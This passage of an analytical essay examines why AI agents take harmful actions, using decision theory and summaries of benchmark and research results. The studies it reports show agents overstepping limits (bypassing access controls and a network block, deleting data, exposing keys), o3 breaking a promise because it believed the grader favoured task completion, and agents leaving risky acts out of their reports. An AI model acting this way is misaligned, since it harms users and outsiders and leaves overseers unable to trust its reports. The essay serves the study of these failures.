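| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 58% | 82% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 89% | 18% | 78% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 87% | 58% | 69% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 46% | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 54% | 44% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 21% | 89% | 17% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 73% | 43% | 63% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 36% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 39% | 21% | 14% |
| Average | 81% | 41% | 61% | 27% |

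The two small models, Llama and Qwen, did the least damage with the ordinary prompt, mainly because they weren't capable enough to finish what they started.

These rates do not measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary work, because Shayegani and colleagues tried tasks on several agents and kept only the tasks that reliably produced the behaviour. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 94% of a sample of 48 runs, but it overcounted on the contradictory and impossible tasks, where the humans confirmed only 7 of the 10 runs it marked as blind. Those tasks had the highest average rate of blind intentions, at 87%.

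The examples in the paper suggest that the totals include several different errors. GPT-4.1 was shown the death threat but reasoned only about where to click and which keyboard shortcuts to use, and gave no sign of having considered the harm. In the decision rule, a harm that an agent never considers counts as zero, so the agent chooses as if it had judged the harm trivial. But such an agent has made no estimate to correct, so better information about the size of the harm might not help.

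Other agents noticed the danger. When o4-mini received the 777 task with a prompt to consider safety, it wrote that the setting was insecure and recommended a safer one, then applied 777 anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to create a 20,000 GB swap partition on a 54 GB disk. It called this "both unsafe and unrealistic" but went ahead because the user had requested it. Both agents may have thought the damage would be minor, given it too little weight, or assumed that a user who asks for something has accepted the consequences. Shayegani and colleagues illustrate these patterns without counting them, so the paper doesn't show what share of the 81% involved underrating the harm and what share involved never considering it. Some of the harm would also have fallen on other people, such as the recipient of the death threat, and an agent can cause that kind of harm without underestimating the harm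 to its principal.

### Stating the stakes, marking the danger and asking

The reflective prompt, which tells agents to think about consequences, cut the average rate of completed harmful actions from 41% to 27% and Claude Opus 4's rate of blind intentions by two thirds. This fits the idea that many agents had not considered the harm. However, a prompt that stresses safety may also change how much weight agents give to safety, so the improvement doesn't show which error the prompt corrected.

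Stating the specific danger is a more direct remedy. In Zhou and colleagues' office tasks, one sentence in the user's instruction prevented most of the harmful actions. That sentence revealed both the danger and its severity, so it could have corrected either a probability error or a stakes error. Some models also ignore penalties even when the prompt states them explicitly.

A tool could also label irreversible operations, for example with a warning that a command will delete a volume and every backup on it. This would correct a factual error about the stakes, provided the agent reads the warning before it acts. It would not help if the agent knows the photographs are the only copies but thinks nobody wants them. The evidence for such labels is indirect, because Shayegani and colleagues tested only general prompts, and the scorer in *NEXUS*, which accounts for irreversible steps, is separate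 from the agent.

Asking the principal is the natural remedy for an evaluative error, since the principal knows best what they care about. But the case for asking is mostly theoretical. Agents in Shayegani and colleagues' benchmark could only act, declare the task finished or declare failure, so the results don't show whether asking would have helped. The theory also depends on the human being competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

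Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the agent might misunderstand even a sensible principal's answer. For the agent that is 99.9% sure the photographs are clutter, asking is worth only 90 cents more than deleting at once. If it thinks there is more than about a 0.9% chance of mistaking a yes for a no, or the reverse, it will prefer to delete without asking, even if asking is free. Neth adds that agents that give special weight to the worst case, which might seem safer, sometimes prefer to avoid information because it could mislead them.

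Asking the principal also helps only if the principal knows the relevant facts. If the PocketOS agent had asked whether it could delete a volume to fix a credential problem in staging, someone might have said yes. They would almost certainly have said no if told that the volume held the live database and its backups, but the agent could only have told them this after finding out what was on the volume.

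## Giving the principal's interests too little weight

An agent with the weight error could inspect a storage volume, find the live database on it, correctly work out what the company stands to lose, and delete the volume anyway. In the earlier example, this agent knew that the deletion had an expected cost of $1,000 but counted it as $50. Better information wouldn't have changed its decision, because it already had the right figures.

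### What the agent puts first

An agent can discount its principal's losses in three ways. It may value finishing its task far more than the principal does. It may be indifferent to one kind of harm, such as the exposure of private data, while giving other losses their full weight. Or it may have a competing goal that the principal never asked for, such as gaining more computing capacity or getting a high score from the program that grades its work.

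Suppose a company's agent has three chances to act without asking, each with an expected cost to the company of $1,000. Deleting a volume would save $100 of an engineer's time but put data at risk. Sending customer records to an outside service would also save $100 but put the customers' privacy at risk. Deleting a volume unrelated to the task would free some computing capacity but save the company nothing. The agent that overvalues its task counts each dollar saved on it as $20. The agent that is indifferent to privacy counts privacy losses at 5% of their cost, and the agent with a competing goal values the extra capacity at $2,000.

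| Agent | Delete a volume for the task | Send out records for the task | Delete an unrelated volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overvalues the task | Deletes ($2,000 against $1,000) | Sends ($2,000 against $1,000) | Leaves it ($0 against $1,000) |
| Indifferent to privacy | Asks ($100 against $1,000) | Sends ($100 against $50) | Leaves it ($0 against $1,000) |
| Wants computing capacity | Asks ($100 against $1,000) | Asks ($100 against $1,000) | Deletes ($2,000 against $1,000) |

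The pattern distinguishes the agents only because they all judge the odds and the stakes correctly. An agent that cared about privacy but wrongly thought the outside service was secure would also send the records.

A request covers only a small part of what a person wants. Someone who asks an agent to fix a credential problem also wants to keep the company's database, but would rarely think to mention it. Overvaluing the task is easy to mistake for devotion to the principal, because the agent works harder than a more careful one would at something the principal does want. Most of the time the principal gets the benefit and sees no damage.

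*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that summarises patient records for doctors in an overwhelmed hospital. Another ambulance is on its way and the staff are impatient for the next summary. The system proposes uploading the records to an external service because that would be faster. Nobody in the scenario has a bad motive, and the system is trying to help the doctors, but its proposal would send confidential records outside the hospital.

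Chen and colleagues call this "intrinsic value misalignment", misalignment that comes from the agent's own decision process and not from misuse or malfunction. They tested 21 agents on scenarios of this kind and found it common. However, they assume that the agent is working reliably, which doesn't rule out an ordinary false belief. The hospital's system may have overvalued speed or cared too little about privacy, but it may also have thought that the hospital had approved the service. The persona in the prompt and whether the scenario was presented as real also strongly affected how often agents misbehaved. An agent that thinks a scenario is fictional may be misjudging the stakes.

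### How scoring can reward recklessness

Training can make an agent reckless without giving it any false belief. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an argument about exams. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability c of being right, guessing earns c points on average and abstaining earns zero. So to maximize its expected score, the model should guess however unsure it is.

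Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. Answering is better than abstaining only if

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above t.

If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) If a model is 90% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. At 75% confidence the expected score is zero, and at 60% it is −0.6, so the model should answer "I don't know".

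Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 60% confident in its answer to each of 100 questions. If it answers them all, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, which earns 60 points under the first rule and loses 60 under the second. A model trained on the first rule would learn to answer every question, even though its own confidence implies that about 40 of its answers will be wrong. Its confidence is accurate, but the scoring gave it no reason to avoid mistakes.

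Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a software patch passes if it satisfies the tests.

A coding agent could learn to delete volumes in the same way. Suppose its training gives it one point for finishing a job, nothing for stopping to ask, and no deduction for destroying data. The highest-scoring policy is to delete any volume that blocks the job, whether the chance that it holds live data is 2% or 50%. The agent may still estimate that chance accurately, but the estimate doesn't affect its score.

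To correct this with a penalty, we can let one point stand for the $100 that a harmless deletion saves. A harmful deletion saves the same $100 but destroys $50,000 worth of data, a net loss of $49,900, or 499 points. Setting t/(1 − t) equal to 499 gives t = 0.998. The agent should delete a volume only if it is more than 99.8% confident that the volume holds no live data, which matches the 0.2% limit in the original example.

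The argument shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but a real model may not learn exactly that. It may learn a habit of going ahead without weighing anything, or its beliefs may get worse as well. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training on text but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. It may have known it was guessing, or it may have been overconfident each time.

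Guessing isn't always a weight error, either. If the user asks for a best guess, a model that guesses is doing what the user wants. It becomes a problem when the model guesses in the same way where mistakes could do serious harm. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each test, so that a single model can learn to be bold or careful as needed. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely real-world harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users. This is a serious gap for an agent with access to many companies' systems, since one company's database may be worth a thousand times as much as another's.

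### When the goal is the score itself

A model trained to get high scores may come to pursue whatever its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and looks for it in OpenAI's o3. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model that serves the grader usually acts like one that serves the developers.

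To separate them, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what OpenAI's grader and leadership wanted. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demanded honesty. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. Teaching the models only about the grader would not have worked, because a model that wanted to please its developers might have assumed they agreed with the grader.

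Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of o3, both saved during a training run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Each version did a coding job in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it couldn't finish the job without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
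|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that served its developers would have done the opposite and kept its promise more often when it believed the leadership wanted honesty. The late version's behaviour also doesn't fit a simple obsession with finishing the job, because the model usually gave up on the job when it believed the grader preferred honesty. The behaviour looks more like the result of a competing goal, though this goal would look the same as devotion to the task wherever the grader rewards finished tasks.

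The late version was already breaking promises at about the same rate before it read any of the documents, so it had not learned to do so from them. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A similar gap appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

Højmark and colleagues also compared four versions of o3 from across the run, using harmless preferences such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions followed the grader more strongly, whereas results changed little for conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

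The grader's preferences also influenced models more after other researchers had trained them to cheat on coding tests. When the preference was about how to write loops, such training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

Reinforcement learning does not have this effect on every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this stage of training, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may also occur without wider misbehaviour. According to *rl creates split personas*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that training Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of cheating strategies made it very reward-seeking but did not cause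 the wider misbehaviour seen in similar experiments.

### Why some habits spread in training

If reinforcement learning changes a model's goals only some of the time, developers need to know which features of the training are responsible. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

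Variety in training might favor reward-seeking because it makes local tricks less useful. Suppose a model gets 1,000 practice runs, all in one environment. A trick that works only there could earn a reward in every run. If the runs are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick is useful in only ten of them, but working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 1,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. This is a problem for developers, who often add variety in the hope that a model will learn the intended goal and not a local trick.

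A trait can also spread without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a model that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depends only on an action's quality, but high-quality actions are also more likely to have an unrelated trait. As training makes good actions more common, it would tend to make the trait more common too. An agent might similarly become more willing to act without asking if the attempts that succeeded in training happened to be the ones in which it didn't stop to ask. This could happen without anyone rewarding recklessness or the agent underestimating any danger.

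### Unsafe workarounds after ordinary errors

An agent that overvalues its task might behave well until something gets in its way. In *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Cornell University tested agents using models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. They simulated everyday obstacles, such as a missing file, a web page that returned a "not found" error, or something the agent lacked permission to open. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agent responded with at least one act that an automated judge rated medium or high risk. Agents searched private files, bypassed access controls and sent unsolicited emails to strangers. In 406 successful runs without an obstacle, the judge found one medium-risk act and no high-risk ones.

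Jha and colleagues call these episodes "accidental meltdowns" and attribute them to developers optimising agents for helpfulness and task completion without sufficiently constraining how the agents recover from errors. On this explanation, the agents overvalue the task. That would explain why they behaved well in runs without obstacles, where they could finish the job without putting anything else at risk. But an obstacle can also confuse an agent, and the individual runs include examples of both overvaluing and confusion.

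In one run, an agent could not open a file because it lacked permission. It searched the machine and learned from a log that it could act as an administrator. Without asking the user, it then printed the machine's entire environment, which contained the secret value it wanted and the researchers' OpenAI key. The agent may have assumed that a user who wanted the value would approve of it using these powers, but that would hardly explain why it exposed everything else.

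Another agent requested a dataset that did not exist and received a web page instead. It read the page's HTML as a table of data, produced meaningless statistics and reported success. This looks like confusion, although an agent less inclined to report success might have noticed that the data began with an HTML tag.

The most suggestive case involved Claude Opus 4.8, which ran into a network block, investigated it and stopped. The researchers were using a mode that prompts an agent to continue until it reaches the user's goal. After being prompted, the agent found a way round the block and saved the instructions in a memory that later agents would read. It had learned about the block before it stopped, so a new factual mistake probably doesn't explain the change. The prompt may have led the agent to give finishing a higher priority, but it may also have led the agent to think the user approved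 of the workaround.

More thinking did not reduce the rate of meltdowns. If the agents had overlooked the danger, one might expect extra thought to help at least a little. But extra thought also gives an agent more time to invent workarounds, and it can't supply facts the agent lacks. Five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour, mostly ones that take technical skill, became steadily more common in newer and larger OpenAI models. Stronger models may give more weight to finishing the task, or they may only be better at finding a way to do it.

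The agents' final reports left out about half of the medium- and high-risk behaviours, including 41% of those they had carried out successfully. An agent might leave something out to conceal it, or because it didn't consider it worth mentioning. The study did not measure what the agents believed, so it can't show what share of the meltdowns came from weight errors. The judge rated the risk of each act without comparing the expected harm to the user with the expected benefit, so the 65% figure is not a rate of reckless decisions. Some of the harm would have been to outsiders, such as the website owners who received the emails.

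### Does it matter that there was no hidden goal?

Anthropic's investigators gave a similar explanation for the incident in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview shut down other people's evaluation jobs. If they are right, the model was pursuing its assigned task and had no unrelated hidden goal, which rules out one kind of competing goal. The model could still have overvalued its task or cared too little about the other users, and both are weight errors.

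Such priorities are themselves misaligned by Christiano's definition. A model that knew the researcher wanted the other jobs left running, but stopped them all, was not trying to do what the researcher wanted, even if it was trying hard to do the part the researcher had mentioned. Højmark and colleagues take this view of the o3 experiment. They call it "a clear alignment failure" when a model acknowledges the conflict and still breaks its promise, even though it does so to complete the coding job.

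The absence of a hidden goal is still good news. An agent that only wants to finish its current task has no reason to save resources for later, or to behave well in tests so that it can pursue another aim after release. Its priorities also change with its instructions, whereas a hidden goal would persist from one task to the next, so a user can redirect the agent by giving it something else to do.

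But an agent can be dangerous within a single task. The fixed-objective agent in the photographs example aimed only to tidy the disk, yet it would have deleted the folder even after its owner said no. The meltdown experiments suggest that agents can also leave unsafe acts out of their reports without having any aim beyond the task.

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date "by essentially all available measures", but says the model's rare misaligned actions can be very concerning because it is so capable. It also warns that its current methods could easily fail to prevent catastrophic actions by much more advanced systems. A passage of the system card that Jha and colleagues quote counts dangerous misunderstandings of a user's request among the possible sources of "misaligned intentions", which makes the label broader than Christiano's, since his excludes honest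 misunderstandings.

### Changing what a model cares about

To correct a weight error, developers have to change the model's priorities in a way that carries over to situations the training didn't include. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested several ways of doing this on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving good advice is quite different from behaving well. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

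Training the model directly on cases like those in the test was less useful, because it improved the model's test score but not its behaviour in separate audits. The model may have learned what to do in one kind of scenario without coming to care any more about the people in it.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported encouraging results from reinforcement learning that rewarded beneficial traits in realistic conversations. The improvements extended to situations unlike those in the training and persisted when testers pressured the models to misbehave. The traits included awareness of risk as well as fairness and truthfulness, so some of the improvement could have come from the models getting better at detecting dangers rather than from a change in their priorities.

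A reward-seeking model that has learned what its graders now want would probably also score well after value training. In the o3 experiment, the late version broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Anyone who saw only those runs would have thought it was the more trustworthy of the two versions.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was less hopeful in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An agent trained to protect databases might therefore still shut down a colleague's evaluation jobs.

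## Why choices alone cannot reveal the cause

In the original example, three agents deleted the same volume, each because it had one figure wrong. Even a longer record of their choices might not distinguish them. For every agent that maximises expected value, there are others with different beliefs and different values that would make the same choice on every occasion, so an agent that misjudges the odds may never act differently from one that doesn't care.

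### Trading probability against value

Let s stand for a possible state of the world, such as "the volume is live" or "the volume is empty". An agent gives each state a probability P(s), and gives each action a value u(a, s) in that state. It ranks actions by their expected value,

V(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

where Σ means adding up over all the states. Now choose any positive number k(s) for each state and use these numbers to build another agent. Multiply each probability by k(s), and divide the results by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1 again. Then divide every value in state s by k(s):

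P′(s) = k(s) × P(s) / Z

u′(a, s) = u(a, s) / k(s)

The new agent's expected value for an action is

V′(a) = Σ [k(s) × P(s) / Z] × [u(a, s) / k(s)] = V(a) / Z

The factor k(s) cancels in every state. Z is positive and the same for every action, so dividing by it can't change the ranking of the actions. The two agents therefore always make the same choices, even though they disagree about the odds and the stakes.

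Take the agent that correctly sees a 2% chance of losing $50,000. Multiplying the probability of a live volume by 0.05 and that of an empty one by about 1.02 produces an agent that sees a 0.1% chance of losing $1,000,000. (Z is exactly 1 here, so even the expected values match.)

| | The 2% agent | The 0.1% agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the volume is live | 2% | 0.1% |
| Loss from deleting live data | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
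| Worth of the saved hour if the volume is live | $100 | $2,000 |
| Worth of the saved hour if it is empty | $100 | $98.10 |
| Expected value of deleting | −$900 | −$900 |
| Expected value of asking | $0 | $0 |

Both agents ask, and giving them more options would not help us tell them apart. If they could copy the volume for $30 and then delete it, the plan would be worth $70 to each, and both would choose it. The 0.1% agent is badly wrong about both the odds and the stakes, but the two errors are equal and opposite, so nobody watching it would find anything to correct.

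The same arithmetic applies to reckless agents. The agent with the probability error puts the chance of a live volume at 0.1% and deletes the volume. Multiplying that probability by 20 gives a second agent, which correctly puts the chance at 2% but counts everything that happens in the live case at a twentieth of its worth, so it also deletes the volume. The second agent has almost exactly the weight error, except that it also discounts the hour it saves in the live case, from $100 to $5.

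### Watching the agent learn

New evidence changes an agent's probabilities, but the change need not reveal what they were. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of seeing the evidence in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two agents agree on those chances, k(s) remains after the multiplication and still cancels against the values.

Suppose the volume is named "scratch", a name 20 times as common among empty volumes as among live ones. The 2% agent lowers its estimate to about 0.1%, and the 0.1% agent lowers its own to 0.005%. Deleting is now worth $49.03 to the 2% agent and $48.15 to the other, so both stop asking and delete the volume.

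A track record cannot reveal the cause either. Suppose an agent deletes 1,000 volumes, destroys live data 20 times, and then starts asking before it deletes anything. The natural explanation is that it underestimated the risk at first and then learned better, since an agent with a fixed weight of 0.05 would have carried on. But an agent that knew the odds all along could behave the same way if it came to care more about data with each loss. The proof covers this case too if a "state" describes the whole history of the volumes, not just the contents of one, because k can then differ between histories.

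To rule out the growing-concern explanation, an investigator has to assume that the agent's values stayed the same while it learned. This assumption is often reasonable, but it is less safe for a language model than for most people, because a few lines in a prompt can change the model's priorities.

### Measuring belief with bets

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure both what people believe and what they value from their choices between gambles. He started with an "ethically neutral" proposition, meaning one whose truth the person doesn't care about for its own sake. A coin toss will usually do. If someone prefers tea to coffee, but doesn't mind whether a gamble pays tea on heads and coffee on tails or the other way round, they must think heads and tails equally likely. A tester can then use this 50% event to measure how much the person values various prizes, and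 use those values to measure the person's other beliefs.

Suppose an AI agent wants credits and is indifferent between 20 credits for certain and a ticket that pays 1,000 credits if a volume is live. Its degree of belief that the volume is live appears to be 20/1,000, or 2%. This assumes that a credit is worth as much to the agent whether or not the volume is live. If credits are worth only half as much to it when the volume is live, the same indifference implies a degree of belief of about 3.9%. An agent that cares about its principal also cares whether a volume holds the company's database, so the tester cannot safely assume that credits are worth the same in both cases. The tester also needs a prize that the agent wants and a bet that it expects someone to honour, and neither is easy to arrange for a language model.

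Leonard Savage, a statistician, made a similar assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. He listed conditions under which a person's preferences fit expected utility with a single set of probabilities. The probabilities are unique because he assumes each outcome has the same utility in every state, so k(s) must also be the same in every state. For an AI agent, this would mean finishing the task is worth the same whether or not the volume is live.

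Savage's method requires the agent to compare imaginary actions that each produce a single outcome in every state. This makes it hard to defend the method by describing outcomes more fully, so that "task finished, database lost" and "task finished, nothing lost" count as different outcomes. No action can lose a database when the volume is empty, yet the method would require the agent to consider one that does.

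Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, raised the matter with Savage. A well-known example from this debate is a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. Suppose he thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, and money would be worth a fifth as much to him without her. A $100 bet on her survival is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him. A lottery ticket with a chance q of paying $100 is worth q × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 60q, so he values the two equally when q is 83%. An observer who ignored the change in the value of money would conclude that he was 83% sure she would live.

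In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that meeting all of Savage's conditions does not remove the ambiguity. A simplified version of their example uses two currencies. Tomorrow a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 150 yen. A trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 in the first case and a ticket that pays $1 in the second. If a dollar has the same value to the trader in both cases, the trader thinks they are equally likely. But the tickets are also worth 100 yen and 150 yen, respectively. If a yen has the same value in both cases instead, the trader gives the 100-yen case a probability of 60%. Nothing in the trader's choices shows which currency to treat as constant. For an AI agent, the two currencies might be dollars saved for the company and points from a grader.

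The economist Edi Karni likewise argued that the probabilities in Savage's theory need not be what the person believes. In 1983, Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed collecting more data by asking people what they would choose if the odds were a given figure. This is difficult with people, who may be unable to set aside their own view of the odds. A tester can write the odds into an AI agent's prompt, but then has to assume that the agent believes them.

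### What signal detection can separate

Psychologists who study how people detect faint signals, such as a blip on a radar screen, face a similar problem. An operator who misses a blip may have poor eyesight or may be reluctant to raise the alarm. Signal detection theory can distinguish between these two explanations, and it can do the same for an agent that examines many volumes.

Suppose each volume gives the agent an overall impression of danger, which it can place on a scale. The impressions vary, but live volumes tend to look more dangerous than empty ones. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the **sensitivity**, d′. It is a measure of discrimination. To find it, a tester needs only the share of live volumes that the agent asks about, H, and the share of empty volumes that it asks about, F:

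d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. (This form assumes that the impressions of live and empty volumes both follow bell curves with the same spread.)

The agent also needs a threshold for asking. It should ask when its evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a live volume as from an empty one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a needless question / cost of a wrong deletion]

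The first bracket is the prior odds that a volume is empty, and the second is the ratio of the payoffs. In the running example, a needless question costs $100 and a wrong deletion costs a net $49,900, so β = 49 × 100/49,900 ≈ 0.098. The agent should ask even if the evidence is ten times as likely to come from an empty volume as from a non-empty one.

| Agent | Odds that a volume is empty | Net cost of a wrong deletion, as the agent counts it | β | Live volumes it asks about | Empty volumes it asks about |
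|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 49 to 1 | $49,900 | 0.098 | 98% | 56% |
| Probability error (thinks p is 0.1%) | 999 to 1 | $49,900 | 2.0 | 74% | 9% |
| Stakes error (thinks the loss is $2,550) | 49 to 1 | $2,450 | 2.0 | 74% | 9% |
| Weight error (w is 0.051) | 49 to 1 | $2,450 | 2.0 | 74% | 9% |

The last two columns assume a sensitivity of 2. A tester who saw only those columns could work out that all four agents are equally good at telling live volumes from empty ones, and that three of them need far stronger evidence than the fourth before they ask. The tester could not say why, because β is the product of the odds and the payoffs, and the behaviour reveals only that product.

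An agent with a sensitivity of only 0.5 and the correct threshold would still ask about practically every volume, like the earlier agent that rated them all at 2%. So if an agent often deletes live data without asking, low sensitivity alone doesn't explain it. Either its threshold is wrong or it thinks its evidence is better than it is.

### When the agent may not be rational

All these results assume that the agent maximises expected value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about machines designed to infer what humans want from human behaviour, like the robot in an assistance game, but their argument applies to any agent whose preferences are inferred from its behaviour.

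Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes every bias and false belief that affects the agent's choices. In these terms, a probability error belongs to the planner and a weight error belongs to the reward function. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation, so the difficulty they describe does not come from limited observation.

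Their first theorem is that any policy is compatible with any reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. The PocketOS agent's actions are therefore compatible with a reward function that puts protecting the database above all else, paired with a planner that deletes volumes regardless.

No investigator would take that explanation seriously, and the usual reason would be that it is contrived. Occam's razor says to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they find that some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest. Three of them fit any policy:

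- The agent values nothing, and its planner outputs the policy regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the *lowest* immediate reward.

Suppose the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long. Any correct explanation must generate the policy when its planner is applied to its reward function, so its program can't be much shorter than that. The absurd explanations are simple because each adds only a short wrapper, perhaps 200 bits, to the policy. If the true explanation took 1,000,500 bits, a rule that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit would make the absurd one 2^300 times as probable.

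They also prove that reversing both parts of an explanation barely changes its length. An agent that wants to keep the data safe and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants to destroy the data but always does the opposite of what would achieve this. Since the two explanations are almost equally long, we can't identify the right one by choosing the simpler one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal support, that the true explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, but the proofs do not show this. They argue that a realistic account of human bias has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for recovering motives from behaviour. These are reasons to expect a long explanation of human behaviour, but they apply less directly to an AI agent, whose motives might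 be simpler. Even if the true explanation were as short as the absurd ones, simplicity would still not single it out.

Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, so the theorem applies only to "reasonable" languages, and there is no agreed definition of those. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the razor still fails if it counts running time, to penalize absurd explanations that might be short to write but slow to run. It also fails if the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex, because one absurd explanation can cover half of the situations and a different one the rest.

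A more promising reply is to look inside the agent, which they illustrate with a game of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to please Bob by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that she will lose. These motives are opposites, but each explains her call when paired with a different belief about Bob's hand.

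If Alice were a program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. This works only if the variable named "probability of winning" really represents that probability. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if Alice were human, one could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but that interpreting her behaviour would still depend on assumptions about how people think.

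They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about one another's motives even though behaviour alone can't justify the agreement. It is unclear how many of these assumptions hold for a language model. For the narrower question of what went wrong when an agent deleted a database, an investigator can reasonably set aside the possibilities that the agent wants nothing or always does the opposite of what it wants. But the rescaling proof shows that even if the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs and values, its choices don't reveal which figure is wrong.

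### An assumption that restores part of the answer

Economists call a cause identified if the available data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one explanation. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) works out how much a researcher has to assume to detect mistaken beliefs from a record of decisions. Its main example is New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Under state rules, these judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have underestimated the risk, or may think that detaining people is worse than having some of them miss a court date.

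Rambachan proves that if every characteristic of a defendant can affect the judge's preferences, the record can't establish a mistake, because the judge might care differently about each kind of defendant. So he assumes that some characteristics affect only the judge's *beliefs*, which is called an exclusion restriction. For example, a judge might be more lenient towards young people out of preference, but would care about a history of missed court dates only because it predicts more of them.

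The second obstacle is that nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court. Rambachan addresses this by using the fact that New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them fail to appear. The 10 detained defendants could add at most 10 more failures, for a total of at most 22. A strict judge releases 60 of 100 similar defendants, and 6 of them fail to appear. So at most 16 of the 40 people the strict judge detained, or 40%, would have failed to appear.

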